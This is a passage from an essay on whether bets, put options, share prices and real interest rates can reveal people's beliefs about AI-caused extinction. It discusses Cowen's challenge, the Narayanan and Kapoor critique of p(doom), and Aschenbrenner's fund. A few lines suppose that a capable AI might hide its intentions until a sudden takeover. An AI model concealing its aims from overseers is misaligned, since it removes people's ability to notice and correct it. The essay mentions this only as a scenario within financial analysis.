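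Heath and Tversky explain their result through credit and blame. Experts who bet on their own subject get credit for knowing it if they win and can blame bad luck if they lose. People who bet on a subject they don't understand get little credit for winning and look foolish if they lose.

### Markets in war and death

A similar aversion can stop a market before anyone trades. In July 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was about to open the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson had helped design. Traders would have bet on political stability, economic growth and military activity in eight Middle Eastern countries. The project's website also gave more lurid examples, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project as government-sponsored betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

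Part of the senators' complaint was practical, since a terrorist could have bet on an attack and then carried it out. But the planned stakes were small. An official who wanted to argue that the forecasts might save lives would have had to do so in public, against people who found the idea obscene. Tetlock's experiments suggest that asking for more time to think would not have helped the official.

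The economist Alvin Roth calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others want to stop them. Repugnance changes over time. Life insurance once struck many people as gambling on death, but it became respectable after buyers came to see it as a way to protect their families. British law has separated insurance from gambling since 1774 by forbidding people to insure a life in which they have no stake, which stops them from betting on the deaths of strangers.

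US law restricts exchanges in a similar way. In 2010 Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, the power to block contracts involving war, terrorism or assassination if it judged them contrary to the public interest. In 2011 the commission adopted a rule forbidding exchanges it supervises from listing such contracts. Neither provision mentioned human extinction, but a contract on how AI might kill people would be hard to write without involving one of those subjects.

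These limits can explain why there is no large regulated market in disasters that would leave survivors, but they explain very little about why individuals rarely bet with each other. Caplan, Yudkowsky, Grilo and Colbourn didn't need an exchange, and the obstacles they discussed were repayment and enforcement. The practical objection to betting on death is also weaker for extinction, since somebody who caused it couldn't collect.

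### What a bet does to a reputation

A public bet on extinction can hurt a pessimist's reputation and can hardly improve it. Suppose a researcher bets on extinction by 2030 because their credence in it is 60%, and 60% is exactly right. There is a 40% chance that they will look like a crank in 2030, and a 60% chance that nobody will be alive to give them credit. An optimist who takes the other side can gain reputation and has little to lose. Caplan, who is known for winning his bets, will add this one to his record if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, nobody will be alive to think less of him.

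Stating a probability is much safer than betting. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction by some date can, if it doesn't happen, point out that they always thought survival was far more likely. This may be one reason estimates of extinction risk are so much more common than bets on extinction.

Pessimists also start from an unpopular position. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that people who lose a bet on the conventional view lose little status, because everyone else thought the same, while people who lose a bet against it look overconfident about a strange idea. The commenter worried, without giving evidence, that a norm of betting might discourage people from proposing new ideas at all. Hanson expected the opposite when he imagined Wegener using a bet to get a hearing for continental drift.

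Betting can also make people who worry about AI catastrophe look odd to those they most need to persuade. One essayist who takes the risk seriously imagines a sceptical official asking a worrier whether they save for retirement. The worrier proudly says they have spent their pension on a farewell tour and a bunker full of tinned food, and the official backs away. The essayist argues that campaigners need to look conventional to be taken seriously, so each eccentric financial decision reduces their influence. But if they save normally, critics accuse them of not believing what they say.

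This argument is strongest for extravagant changes in how someone lives, such as building a bunker. A $250 bet with a well-known economist is a much smaller step, and it probably raises a person's standing among people who discuss AI risk. Colbourn said he was betting partly to show how serious he was. A civil servant or a company executive has more to lose, and an executive might also have to explain the bet to investors.

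In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*, Cowen suggests a less flattering reason why people worried about AI turn down financial positions that would pay if it caused trouble. They may find smaller disasters, such as $100 billion in added costs from cyberattacks, too mundane. He imagines one of them protesting that their more dramatic fear is "the social glue that bonds my in-group together". This is conjecture, since his only evidence is the number of mistakes he thinks they make, and he says he is generally not a fan of psychoanalysing opponents.

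The experiments on fans make Cowen's conjecture somewhat plausible, because they show that loyalty affects how people bet. But fans are too eager to bet on their own side. If expecting doom holds a group together, its members should be eager to bet on doom and reluctant to bet against it. Group loyalty could explain why they neglect smaller disasters, as he suggests, but it makes the shortage of bets on extinction harder to explain.

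### Refusing to name a number

Many people who think about AI risk won't give a probability, and some think nobody should. The most detailed case for this view is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2024. They reissued it in 2026, when p(doom) was widely covered in the news, and said the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

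They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on a long-running panel of AI experts. They object that governments may restrict people's freedom based on these particular numbers, and argue that a government that does so owes the public a justification. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that each fails for extinction from AI.

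A forecaster can estimate how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the answer might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal similarly argues that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems, when the worry is about future ones.

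The alternative is to derive the probability from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but that doesn't help them estimate whether people could control the system.

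Without a record or a theory, a forecaster can only ask people to trust their judgement because they have forecast other things well. Narayanan and Kapoor think this fails too. Someone who had forecast elections very accurately wouldn't convince many people that aliens would land within a year. Forecasters' judgements also vary widely. In Karger and colleagues' 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart.

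They add a statistical argument that a track record can't show who overestimates rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would it take to be 95% sure that the first would score better?

If the second forecaster's floor is *ε* (here 0.01), only a fraction *ε* of events are rare enough for the floor to matter. On those events, the better forecaster's advantage on the logarithmic score (a common way of grading forecasts) is proportional to *ε*, so the average advantage over all events is proportional to *ε*², or about one in ten thousand. Luck moves the scores far more than that. Its effect on an average of *N* forecasts shrinks only with the square root of *N*, so detecting the advantage takes roughly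 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, another common method, it takes roughly 1/*ε*⁶, or a trillion.

The calculation is right for the case they describe, but they go too far in concluding that nobody could detect the error. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally on most of those questions, and something like a hundred thousand questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. Asking only about rare events would make the error even easier to detect. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should expect a 95% chance that at least one happens. If none does, the 1% is probably too high. The harder problem, which they raise earlier, is that a good record on 300 other rare events may not carry over to AI.

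Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of existential risk from AI are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. In the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They acknowledge that there could also be reasons for estimates to be too low, but leave them out because they think those who want restrictions should carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for deciding what a government may do, but estimating the size of the risk requires considering the reasons on both sides.

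Some of the people who give numbers would accept much of this criticism. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that only reputation supports the numbers that famous experts give. Her article also shows how easily details get lost, because it turns Hubinger's "within the next decade" into a deadline of 2030.

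People who name a number also risk ridicule. Talking Points Memo accepts that extinction may be a real risk, but compares AI company employees trading probabilities to a late-night dorm-room bull session. It supposes that some choose 27% just to stand out. A cautious scientist could read that and decide to say only that they are worried.

### What a number is for

In a September 2026 Financial Times column, the source of the Hinton quotation, the economist Tim Harford asks what forecasts of doom are meant to achieve. People forecast for many reasons besides accuracy, such as making small talk, winning attention or building a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising his successes, although his method was not especially good. Harford also retells the story of an astrologer who had correctly predicted a death at the court of Louis XI of France. The king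 planned to have him killed, but first asked him when he would die. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and he survived.

Even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company had not asked whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. He wonders whether exchanging p(doom) estimates helps people start a serious conversation about AI or avoid one.

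Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague feelings. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and described herself as an optimist, even though an estimated 15% chance of a crash would be enough to ground a plane.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also argued that people usually give a p(doom) without saying what they assume will be done about the risk. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact as if nobody would try to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies build the systems and work on controlling them at the same time. Suppose an expert says 2% because they expect strict regulation, but would say 10% without it. A politician who cited the 2% as a reason not to regulate would be misunderstanding a forecast that assumes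 regulation.

### Deciding without a number

The usual reply to people who won't give a number is that governments have to decide anyway, and their decisions imply one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. Value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, far less than US agencies do when they assess safety rules. The rule is then worth its cost if the risk *p* satisfies

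0.1 × *p* × $8,000 trillion ≥ $50 billion,

which means a risk of at least about 1 in 16,000. A government that believes those figures and rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that. It has made a judgement about the probability of extinction, and by not stating it has made the judgement harder to criticise. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, 0.38%, is about 60 times higher.

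Narayanan and Kapoor object that such reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is supposed to determine how one should live. When the loss is enormous, they argue, even a made-up probability of 1% can justify spending vast sums or halting AI development. The arithmetic above supports their argument, since almost any figure in the published range would justify the rule. It also assumes that the rule removes a tenth of the risk, which is as much of a guess as the risk itself.

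The essay recommends that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Another reader agreed, but asked why the policies shouldn't also have to make sense if the risk is high. This reader also noticed that the essay calls restrictions on AI development unnecessary and says they would probably increase existential risk. If the uncertainty is too deep for anyone to defend an estimate of 10%, it is hard to see how the authors can be as sure as they seem about whether restrictions would raise or lower the risk.

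Some policies, such as requiring companies to report serious accidents, would be worth having at any plausible level of risk, so people can reasonably support them without naming a number. It is much harder to judge a pause in AI development without one, because a pause would be very hard to justify if the risk is one in a million but might be easy to justify if it is one in ten. Anyone who firmly supports or opposes a pause has to rely on some view of the odds, even if they would never bet on it.

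## Could financial trades serve as the bet?

Someone with a gloomy view of AI can bet on it through a financial exchange, without finding an opponent like Caplan. Strangers trade there without knowing each other's names or opinions, and a clearing house guarantees the payments. Traders don't have to announce their trades, so their reputations are at little risk. Cowen thinks people who fear an AI catastrophe therefore have no good excuse for not trading on it.

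He renewed his challenge in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, in response to the science writer Tom Chivers, who saw no sense in shorting the market. Chivers's median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, in which case a short position would do terribly. He also sees a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, which would make the position pointless.

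Cowen replied that Chivers could keep his shares and add put options, which pay their holder if an asset's price falls below a set level before a set date. Options with a level far below today's price are cheap because they will probably never pay. Cowen suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them and, if nothing goes wrong, treating the money as spent on a mistaken insurance policy. He argued that many of the bad scenarios, and perhaps almost all, include a period of great alarm when the holder could cash in, well before everyone dies. Few people who worry about AI buy these options, and he suspects this is because deep down they expect AI to turn out all right.

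Buying puts is much safer than selling borrowed shares, because the buyer of a put can lose only what they paid for it. Someone who sells a borrowed share at $100 and has to buy it back at $300 loses $200, and the possible loss has no limit because the price can keep rising.

### What $5,000 a year would buy

Suppose a worrier spends $5,000 on one-year puts on a broad index of US shares that stands at 100, and that this buys enough puts to cover $500,000 of shares. The puts then cost 1% of the amount covered, though real prices depend on how nervous traders are. They pay the difference between 70 and the index if it is below 70 when they expire. If the index ends the year at 75, the puts pay nothing. At 60, they pay 10% of $500,000, or $50,000, and at 50 they pay $100,000.

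Suppose, for simplicity, that each year the index either halves or stays above 70. The worrier gains $95,000 in a crash and loses $5,000 otherwise, so they break even on average if the probability of a crash is 5% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash in ten years is about 40%.

Most people who worry about extinction from AI don't claim a probability that high. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years, the figure Hubinger said he would exceed, is about 1% a year if the risk is constant. Suppose someone with that estimate believes the market would always halve before extinction, and also sees a 2% chance each year that it halves in an ordinary crash. They expect the puts to pay out about 3% of the time, so they expect to lose an average of $2,000 a year.

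Cowen could answer that people who buy insurance usually lose money on average, and that they buy it because they would need the payout more than they miss the premium. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to this worrier after a crash, the break-even probability falls to about 2.6% and they should buy the puts. If it would be worth three times as much, the break-even probability is about 1.7%, and even someone who expects only ordinary crashes should buy them.

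This is how the plan looks to four people who value a dollar equally in every case:

| View of AI | Chance of extinction within ten years | Chance each year that the puts pay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears a sudden takeover | 50% | 2% | Refuses |
| Fears a slow, visible crisis | 10% | 3% | Refuses |
| Fears a slow, visible crisis | 50% | 9% | Buys |
| Thinks AI shares are a bubble | 0% | 9% | Buys |

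Buying puts measures belief in a large, visible crash before the puts expire and while the buyer is still alive to use the money, which is different from belief in extinction. In the table, the sceptic who thinks AI is a bubble buys the same puts as one of the most frightened people, while someone equally frightened, who expects a sudden takeover, buys none.

Some worriers say that markets are bad at pricing this kind of long-term risk. Cowen answers that the worriers should then be even keener to buy puts, since the puts would be underpriced. He is right if the market underestimates the risk of a crash. At half the assumed price, the break-even probability would be about 2.5% a year. But if the market underestimates the risk of sudden extinction, the puts aren't a bargain, because they would never pay out.

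In a follow-up on Marginal Revolution, Cowen adds that someone who uses savings to buy put options and then dies suddenly hasn't had to cut their spending. This is true, but the effect is small, since a 7% yearly risk of sudden extinction lowers the break-even probability of a crash from 5% to about 4.7%.

### Would there be a crisis to trade on?

Cowen's argument works best for a slow crisis in which markets keep functioning. For example, AI systems might repeatedly break into banks until investors panic and the index halves. Anyone holding puts could collect while there was still time to spend the money or give it to people trying to stop the next attack.

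The crisis would have to be enormous, though. US shares are worth well over $50 trillion, so the $100 billion in added cybersecurity costs that Cowen accuses worriers of neglecting is less than 0.2% of their value. Those costs wouldn't come close to causing the 30% fall the put requires, unless they made investors fear something much worse. A put that required a smaller fall might pay, but it would cost more and also pay in many ordinary downturns.

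The timing of the fall also matters. If the index fell by 25% in each of three consecutive years, it would end at about 42% of its starting value. Yet someone who bought a new put each year, always set 30% below the current price, would collect nothing at expiry. The blog Strange Loop Canon makes the general point that markets are path dependent, so a trader needs a view about how events will unfold as well as where they will end.

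A boom could end in a sudden loss of control. Cowen quotes a critic on Twitter who expects AIs to control all infrastructure before any humans start worrying about a takeover. Cowen replies that the critic is a human who already worries about one. He argues that if problems multiply in public, other people and the markets will notice them too. He also asks why the critic holds the view so strongly if the coming evidence won't persuade anybody else.

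Strange Loop Canon starts from the same puzzle and asks why a worrier should assume that nobody else can be persuaded before everyone dies. But its author concedes that someone who can't say what will happen or when has very little to bet on. The author also calls the belief that catastrophe will come without warning unfalsifiable. That is a fair description of the bet, but it isn't a reason to think the belief is false.

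Cowen's question is hard to answer for someone who is nearly certain of a sudden catastrophe, but much easier for someone who puts the chance at 10%. The second person can say that a capable AI might hide its intentions, so the final warning may never come, and that they are unsure whether any of this will happen.

For the trade to pay, other people also have to be worried enough to sell their shares. Hubinger's warning on 8 September 2026 made extinction from AI a national news story in the United States, yet the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, didn't peak until 6 October. *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (Kotlikoff, 2026) reports that the index had fallen 8% by the start of November. Investors may not have believed the warning, or they may have believed it and still seen no reason to sell. Either way, anyone who was short gained nothing from four weeks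 of public alarm about extinction, and an 8% fall is far too small for the puts in the example to pay at expiry.

In the remaining case, a boom without a catastrophe, the puts expire worthless every year and cost $50,000 over a decade. A worrier who also owns $500,000 of shares that double in value still comes out $450,000 ahead, so Cowen is right that Chivers's optimism about the economy is no reason to avoid puts. But Chivers mentioned only a boom and a sudden end, and puts are a waste of money in both. To change his mind, Cowen would have to persuade him that the visible crisis is fairly likely.

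By Cowen's account, the podcaster Rob Wiblin raised more practical objections, including that worriers don't know which shares to short or when the trouble will come. Cowen replied that if the choice of shares matters so much, the danger can't be very systemic. He also said that people who expect calamities within ten years should buy some puts now and don't need ten-year contracts. The first reply is sound, since a put on a whole index avoids choosing shares. The second is correct too, but renewing one-year contracts exposes the buyer to changes in their price, and next year's puts will cost more if the first signs of a crisis frighten other investors.

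### Other hedges and the missing insurance

The Economist took up the challenge in September 2026, in an article that Hindustan Times also published as *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. The Economist sympathised with Cowen's wish for accountability and described trades that someone worried about AI could make on its milder dangers. Fear of AI-enabled hacking had helped the share price of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, more than double in six months. An adventurous worrier could also bet against companies especially exposed to hacking and fraud, such as regional banks, by buying credit-default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower fails to repay its debts.

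Buying CrowdStrike shares or betting against a regional bank is even further from a bet on extinction than buying index puts. CrowdStrike's shares cost nearly 200 times its forecast earnings for the next year, so a new buyer profits only if the company does better than other investors already expect. A bet against a regional bank can pay off because of bad property loans. Someone who thinks AI will cause a great deal of crime but no catastrophe has just as much reason to make either trade.

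People can hedge against floods, wildfires or terrorism by buying insurance, and the premiums give the public a rough idea of the risk. Hardly anyone sells such insurance for AI disasters. Earlier in 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, released a template that excludes a wide range of claims for damage caused by generative AI. Several large insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude such risks. A few startups want to offer this coverage, but they are tiny compared with the possible losses.

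According to The Economist, insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks because they need a probability they can estimate, and the evidence is too thin to provide one. Their reluctance therefore doesn't show that they think disaster is likely. An insurer with $100 million also can't pay out $10 billion, however many policies it has sold, so a sensible customer wouldn't pay for more cover than the insurer could afford. Its premiums would reveal very little about the chance of larger losses. Insurers can cope with house fires because they rarely happen all at once, but a failure in a widely used AI system could hit thousands of customers on the same day.

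Strange Loop Canon suggests that someone with a few million dollars could ask a bank to design a product that pays if AI causes a collapse. The product would be complicated and expensive, and the two sides would need the kind of settlement rule that private bettors struggle to write. The Economist also notes that no seller could pay out after extinction.

### Why many worriers own AI shares

Many people who worry about AI have made the opposite trade and bought shares in the companies that build it or supply the chips. Cowen's critics often mention how well this has worked. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the columnist Yglesias (2026) writes that the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety has been mostly bullish. He bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia on their advice and made money. They also advised him to get a job at Anthropic and be paid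 partly in its shares. He didn't, but that would have made him money too. Some people worried about AI safety recommend options that pay if the whole stock market rises rapidly.

Yglesias explains that these people believe AI will become enormously powerful and that this brings a real chance of human extinction. The second belief drives their views on policy, but the first matters more for investment. In financial terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He admits it is a little embarrassing for them that their advice isn't easier to tell apart from AI optimists' advice.

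A standard model of investment supports him. Climateer Invest's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints parts of an essay that models an investor choosing between a safe bond, an AI share and another share. In this model, the best mix doesn't depend on how heavily the investor discounts the future, so a high estimated probability of doom doesn't reduce how much they should hold in shares.

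The same result appears in the simplest version of such a model, with one safe asset and one risky one. The best fraction of savings to hold in the risky asset is

(μ − *r*) / (ησ²),

where μ is the average return on the risky asset, *r* is the safe return, σ measures how much the risky return varies, and η measures how much the investor dislikes risk. If the risky asset returns 5 percentage points more than the safe one, σ is 20% and η is 2, the answer is 0.05/(2 × 0.04), or about 63%. The chance of extinction doesn't appear in the formula. If everyone dies, shares and bonds are equally useless, so the possibility gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It does give the investor a reason to save less in total.

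Cowen would dispute the model's assumption that average returns and their variability stay the same over time. If the stock market crashes on the way to catastrophe, shares are riskier than in the model. So the model doesn't refute him, but it shows that the disagreement is about the crash and has little to do with the probability of extinction.

Cowen isn't impressed by gains on Nvidia. He calls long positions easy bets, because someone can be completely wrong about the world and still earn a normal return on shares. "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul", he writes. This is a good point about an ordinary pension fund, which people hold for many reasons. It is less convincing about someone who put most of their savings into a few AI companies when most investors were ignoring them, because that person took a large risk on the belief that AI would become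 important.

But such a position, like the shares that AI company employees own, is weak evidence of how likely its owner thinks extinction is. Someone who expects AI to take their job might also buy AI shares for protection, since the shares might rise when they lose their wages.

### The risk of being early

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has made some of the largest trades based on a view of where AI is going. In 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted immense spending on chips, data centres and energy, and then started a hedge fund of the same name. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund grew to $45 billion by concentrating on companies that make memory chips and run data centres. Roytburg cites a Wall Street Journal report that the fund borrowed three to four dollars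 for every dollar of its own that it put into these bets.

In July 2026 investors became nervous about how much companies were spending on AI without clear returns. Some of the fund's main holdings fell by 30% or more. It had also shorted software companies, and many of their shares rose, according to NewsX's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Bet Hit A Wall*, citing Reuters. As the portfolio shrank, the fund's lenders demanded more collateral (a margin call). Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what he owned and bet that he would have to sell it.

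Aschenbrenner finally sold most of his publicly traded shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, at more than 10% below their market value. The fund lost about 67% in July, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by The Currency. In a letter to investors quoted by Sen and Saini for Reuters, he said that liquidity had dried up, compared it to a bank run and said he had removed all leverage. The fund survived with about $10 billion and was still up 80% for the year, Roytburg reports. It will keep investing in public shares but stop borrowing from banks to do so, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner commits to rebuilding after Situational Awareness suffers sharp July drawdown*.

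Borrowing could cause this even for someone whose predictions about AI had mostly been profitable. An investor with $1 who borrows $3 owns $4 of shares, and a 25% fall wipes out the investor's own dollar. The fund's shares fell by more than that and it survived, so it presumably hadn't borrowed so heavily against everything it owned. But the lenders wouldn't wait to see whether the shares recovered. A worrier who sold borrowed shares would face the same danger during a boom, even if the crash they predicted came a year later.

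Cowen's plan avoids this danger, because a person who has paid for a put in full never faces a margin call. If they buy too early, they lose the premiums each year.

The fund is also an awkward example for Cowen's claim that short positions reveal what people think. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) describes the holdings that the fund disclosed in May, which included puts covering $8.46 billion of shares in nearly every major AI chip company. That figure is the value of the shares, not the price of the puts, and the filing doesn't show what the fund held in July. Taken at face value, the puts suggested that Aschenbrenner, one of the best-known believers in AI, expected the chip companies' shares to fall sharply. But he may have been protecting his other holdings, or betting that some AI companies would do better than others.

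### When boom and doom cancel out

Share prices are hard to interpret even when nobody has borrowed money. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, answered Cowen by valuing the stock market on a pessimist's assumptions. He estimated that it was worth about 20 times the next year's earnings, the same multiple at which the S&P 500 was trading.

A simple formula shows how a pessimist could value shares the same as the market does. Suppose companies pay out all their profits, investors want a return of *k*, profits grow at a rate *g* for as long as humanity survives, and the chance of extinction each year is δ. Shares should then cost about 1/(*k* + δ − *g*) times next year's profits. With a required return of 7%, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, that is 1/0.05, or 20 times. If AI raises growth to 7% and brings a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the sum in the brackets is still 5%.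 Shares should therefore still cost 20 times profits, so their price wouldn't show which of the two futures investors expect.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) reach a similar conclusion about shares in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. The threat of extinction would lower share values. Safe AI might raise them, but its effect is uncertain because faster growth also leads investors to demand a higher return. They propose looking instead at real interest rates, which should rise in both cases. Shapira partly conceded to Cowen on interest rates.

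### Interest rates as a collective bet

Everyone who saves or borrows helps to set the interest rate, so it can be seen as a bet that the whole economy makes on the future. To see how extinction enters into it, consider someone deciding whether to lend $1 for a year at a real interest rate *r*. If they lend it, they give up a dollar's worth of spending now and receive 1 + *r* dollars next year. They value next year's money less for several reasons:

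- People are impatient and prefer to have things sooner. Call the yearly rate of impatience ρ.
- They might not be alive to spend it. Call the yearly chance of extinction δ.
- They may be richer by then. If their spending grows at a rate *g*, an extra dollar next year is worth (1 + *g*)^(−γ) times as much as one today. The number γ measures how quickly the value of money falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone who is twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

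The lender is indifferent when the dollar they give up is worth the same as the money they expect to receive:

1 = (1 − δ) × (1 + *r*) × (1 + *g*)^(−γ) / (1 + ρ).

Rearranging gives

1 + *r* = (1 + ρ) × (1 + *g*)^γ / (1 − δ),

and when all the rates are small, this is approximately

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*.

If the market rate is lower than this, people would rather spend than lend, and the rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to save. In an online post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an example with impatience of 1%, γ equal to 1 and no added extinction risk. With growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

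Extinction risk has a smaller effect unless the risk is very high. If the chance of extinction within *T* years is *P* and the danger is constant over time, the yearly risk is about −ln(1 − *P*)/*T*. If investors as a whole believe this, the risk raises the real interest rate by the same amount.

| Belief | Added to the real interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.005 |
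| 5% within 100 years (AI researchers, 2023) | 0.05 |
| 10% within ten years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1.1 |
| 50% within ten years | 6.9 |

The AI researchers' figure covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so even 0.05 points is probably an overestimate. Nobody could detect an effect that small in a bond market. But the effect would be obvious if most investors believed there was an even chance of extinction within ten years.

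### What bond prices show

Governments sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and the return on these bonds is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate. The rate on 30-year US bonds of this kind averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, and Britain sold a 50-year one at −2.4% in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded from these rates that investors were decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI, whether safe or deadly, would arrive within ten years. Either investors were right, or they were badly wrong and anyone who saw this could profit.

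The American 30-year rate has risen since then and was around 2.5% in 2025, about a percentage point higher than at the end of 2022. A 10% risk of extinction within ten years would add about that much, but ordinary causes can move the rate by as much, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors expect such a risk. In 2022, the rate went from below zero in March to 1.6% by December, while central banks were raising interest rates to fight inflation. Low real rates are decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth or an even chance of extinction, but they don't show whether investors put the risk at 10% per decade or at practically zero.

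The evidence for the theory is also much stronger for growth than for extinction. Chow and colleagues find that higher real interest rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster economic growth. They find a similar link using professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries over 30 years. To get closer to cause and effect, they look at bursts of valuable patents, which should raise growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates, and the results again point to a clear link.

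They searched the literature and found essentially no studies of how extinction risk affects real interest rates. Their best evidence was about individuals. For example, when a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. That supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but it is weak evidence about how extinction risk would affect the price of US government bonds.

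A disaster that people expect to survive can instead push interest rates down, because people who fear losing their jobs and savings try to save more. So the visible crisis that would make Cowen's puts pay off might cause losses for someone who had bet on rising rates.

In 2025 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-linked bonds, tended to fall after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Under the formula, investors seem to have lowered their forecasts of growth or decided that extreme outcomes, such as extinction or limitless abundance, were less likely. If the releases had made investors more afraid of extinction, one would expect yields to have risen. But there were only a few releases, and many other things move bond yields over several weeks.

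### Why worriers might not move the rate

Interest rates can reflect a belief only if people with a lot of money act on it. As a rough guide, Chow and colleagues suggest treating asset prices as an average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. If the owners of 5% of the world's wealth believed there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and everyone else believed there was none, this average would add only about a third of a percentage point to interest rates. Pension funds and insurers own many of the longest bonds, which they buy to match payments they must make decades from now. A manager who privately expected the world to end in 2036 would still have to provide for pensions due in 2050.

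Chow and colleagues estimate that if the market is wrong, traders could easily make $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. Traders who foresee an event before the market does normally get paid once everyone agrees it has happened, but nobody can collect after extinction. A trader who bets on higher rates because they expect extinction profits only if other investors become frightened, or expect faster growth, while everyone is still alive. The trade is therefore a bet on what other investors will come to believe, much like Fox's proposal to bet on future surveys.

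The trade can also be very uncomfortable to hold. Suppose a bond makes a single inflation-linked payment in 30 years and the real rate starts at 2.5%. If the rate rises to 3.5%, the bond loses about 25% of its value, and someone who had sold it short gains that much before costs. If the rate falls to 1.5%, the bond gains about 34% and the short seller loses that much. Someone worried about AI could be right and still lose a third of the position if a recession lowered the rate that far. Personal borrowing at a fixed rate avoids some of this risk, but individuals pay a much higher rate than governments do.

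Someone who shorted long bonds in March 2022 would have made an excellent return by December, but that return would not have been evidence of foresight about AI.

Even if real rates rose sharply, clearly because of AI, we couldn't conclude from the rise alone that investors feared extinction. They might expect to be rich, since expectations of growth and of extinction both push rates up. In Caleb Maresca's model, rates rise for another reason. Households expect their wealth when transformative AI arrives to determine how much of its labour they will control, so they compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. This competition raises rates even if nobody expects to die.

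## Do people who expect catastrophe live as if they do?

Market prices combine the views of millions of people, so they can't show whether one worried researcher is sincere. Cowen also suggested looking at how people use their own money and time. The cleanest such test involved a religious prophecy.

Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, predicted that the Rapture, in which God would take the saved to heaven, would happen on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, offered about two dozen of his followers a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum, up to $500, after 21 May. They made the same offers to a slightly larger group of Seventh-day Adventists, whose church also expects Christ to return but had not accepted Camping's date. Nearly all the followers took the $5, even when the alternative was $500. The Adventists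 were generally willing to wait for a modestly larger payment.

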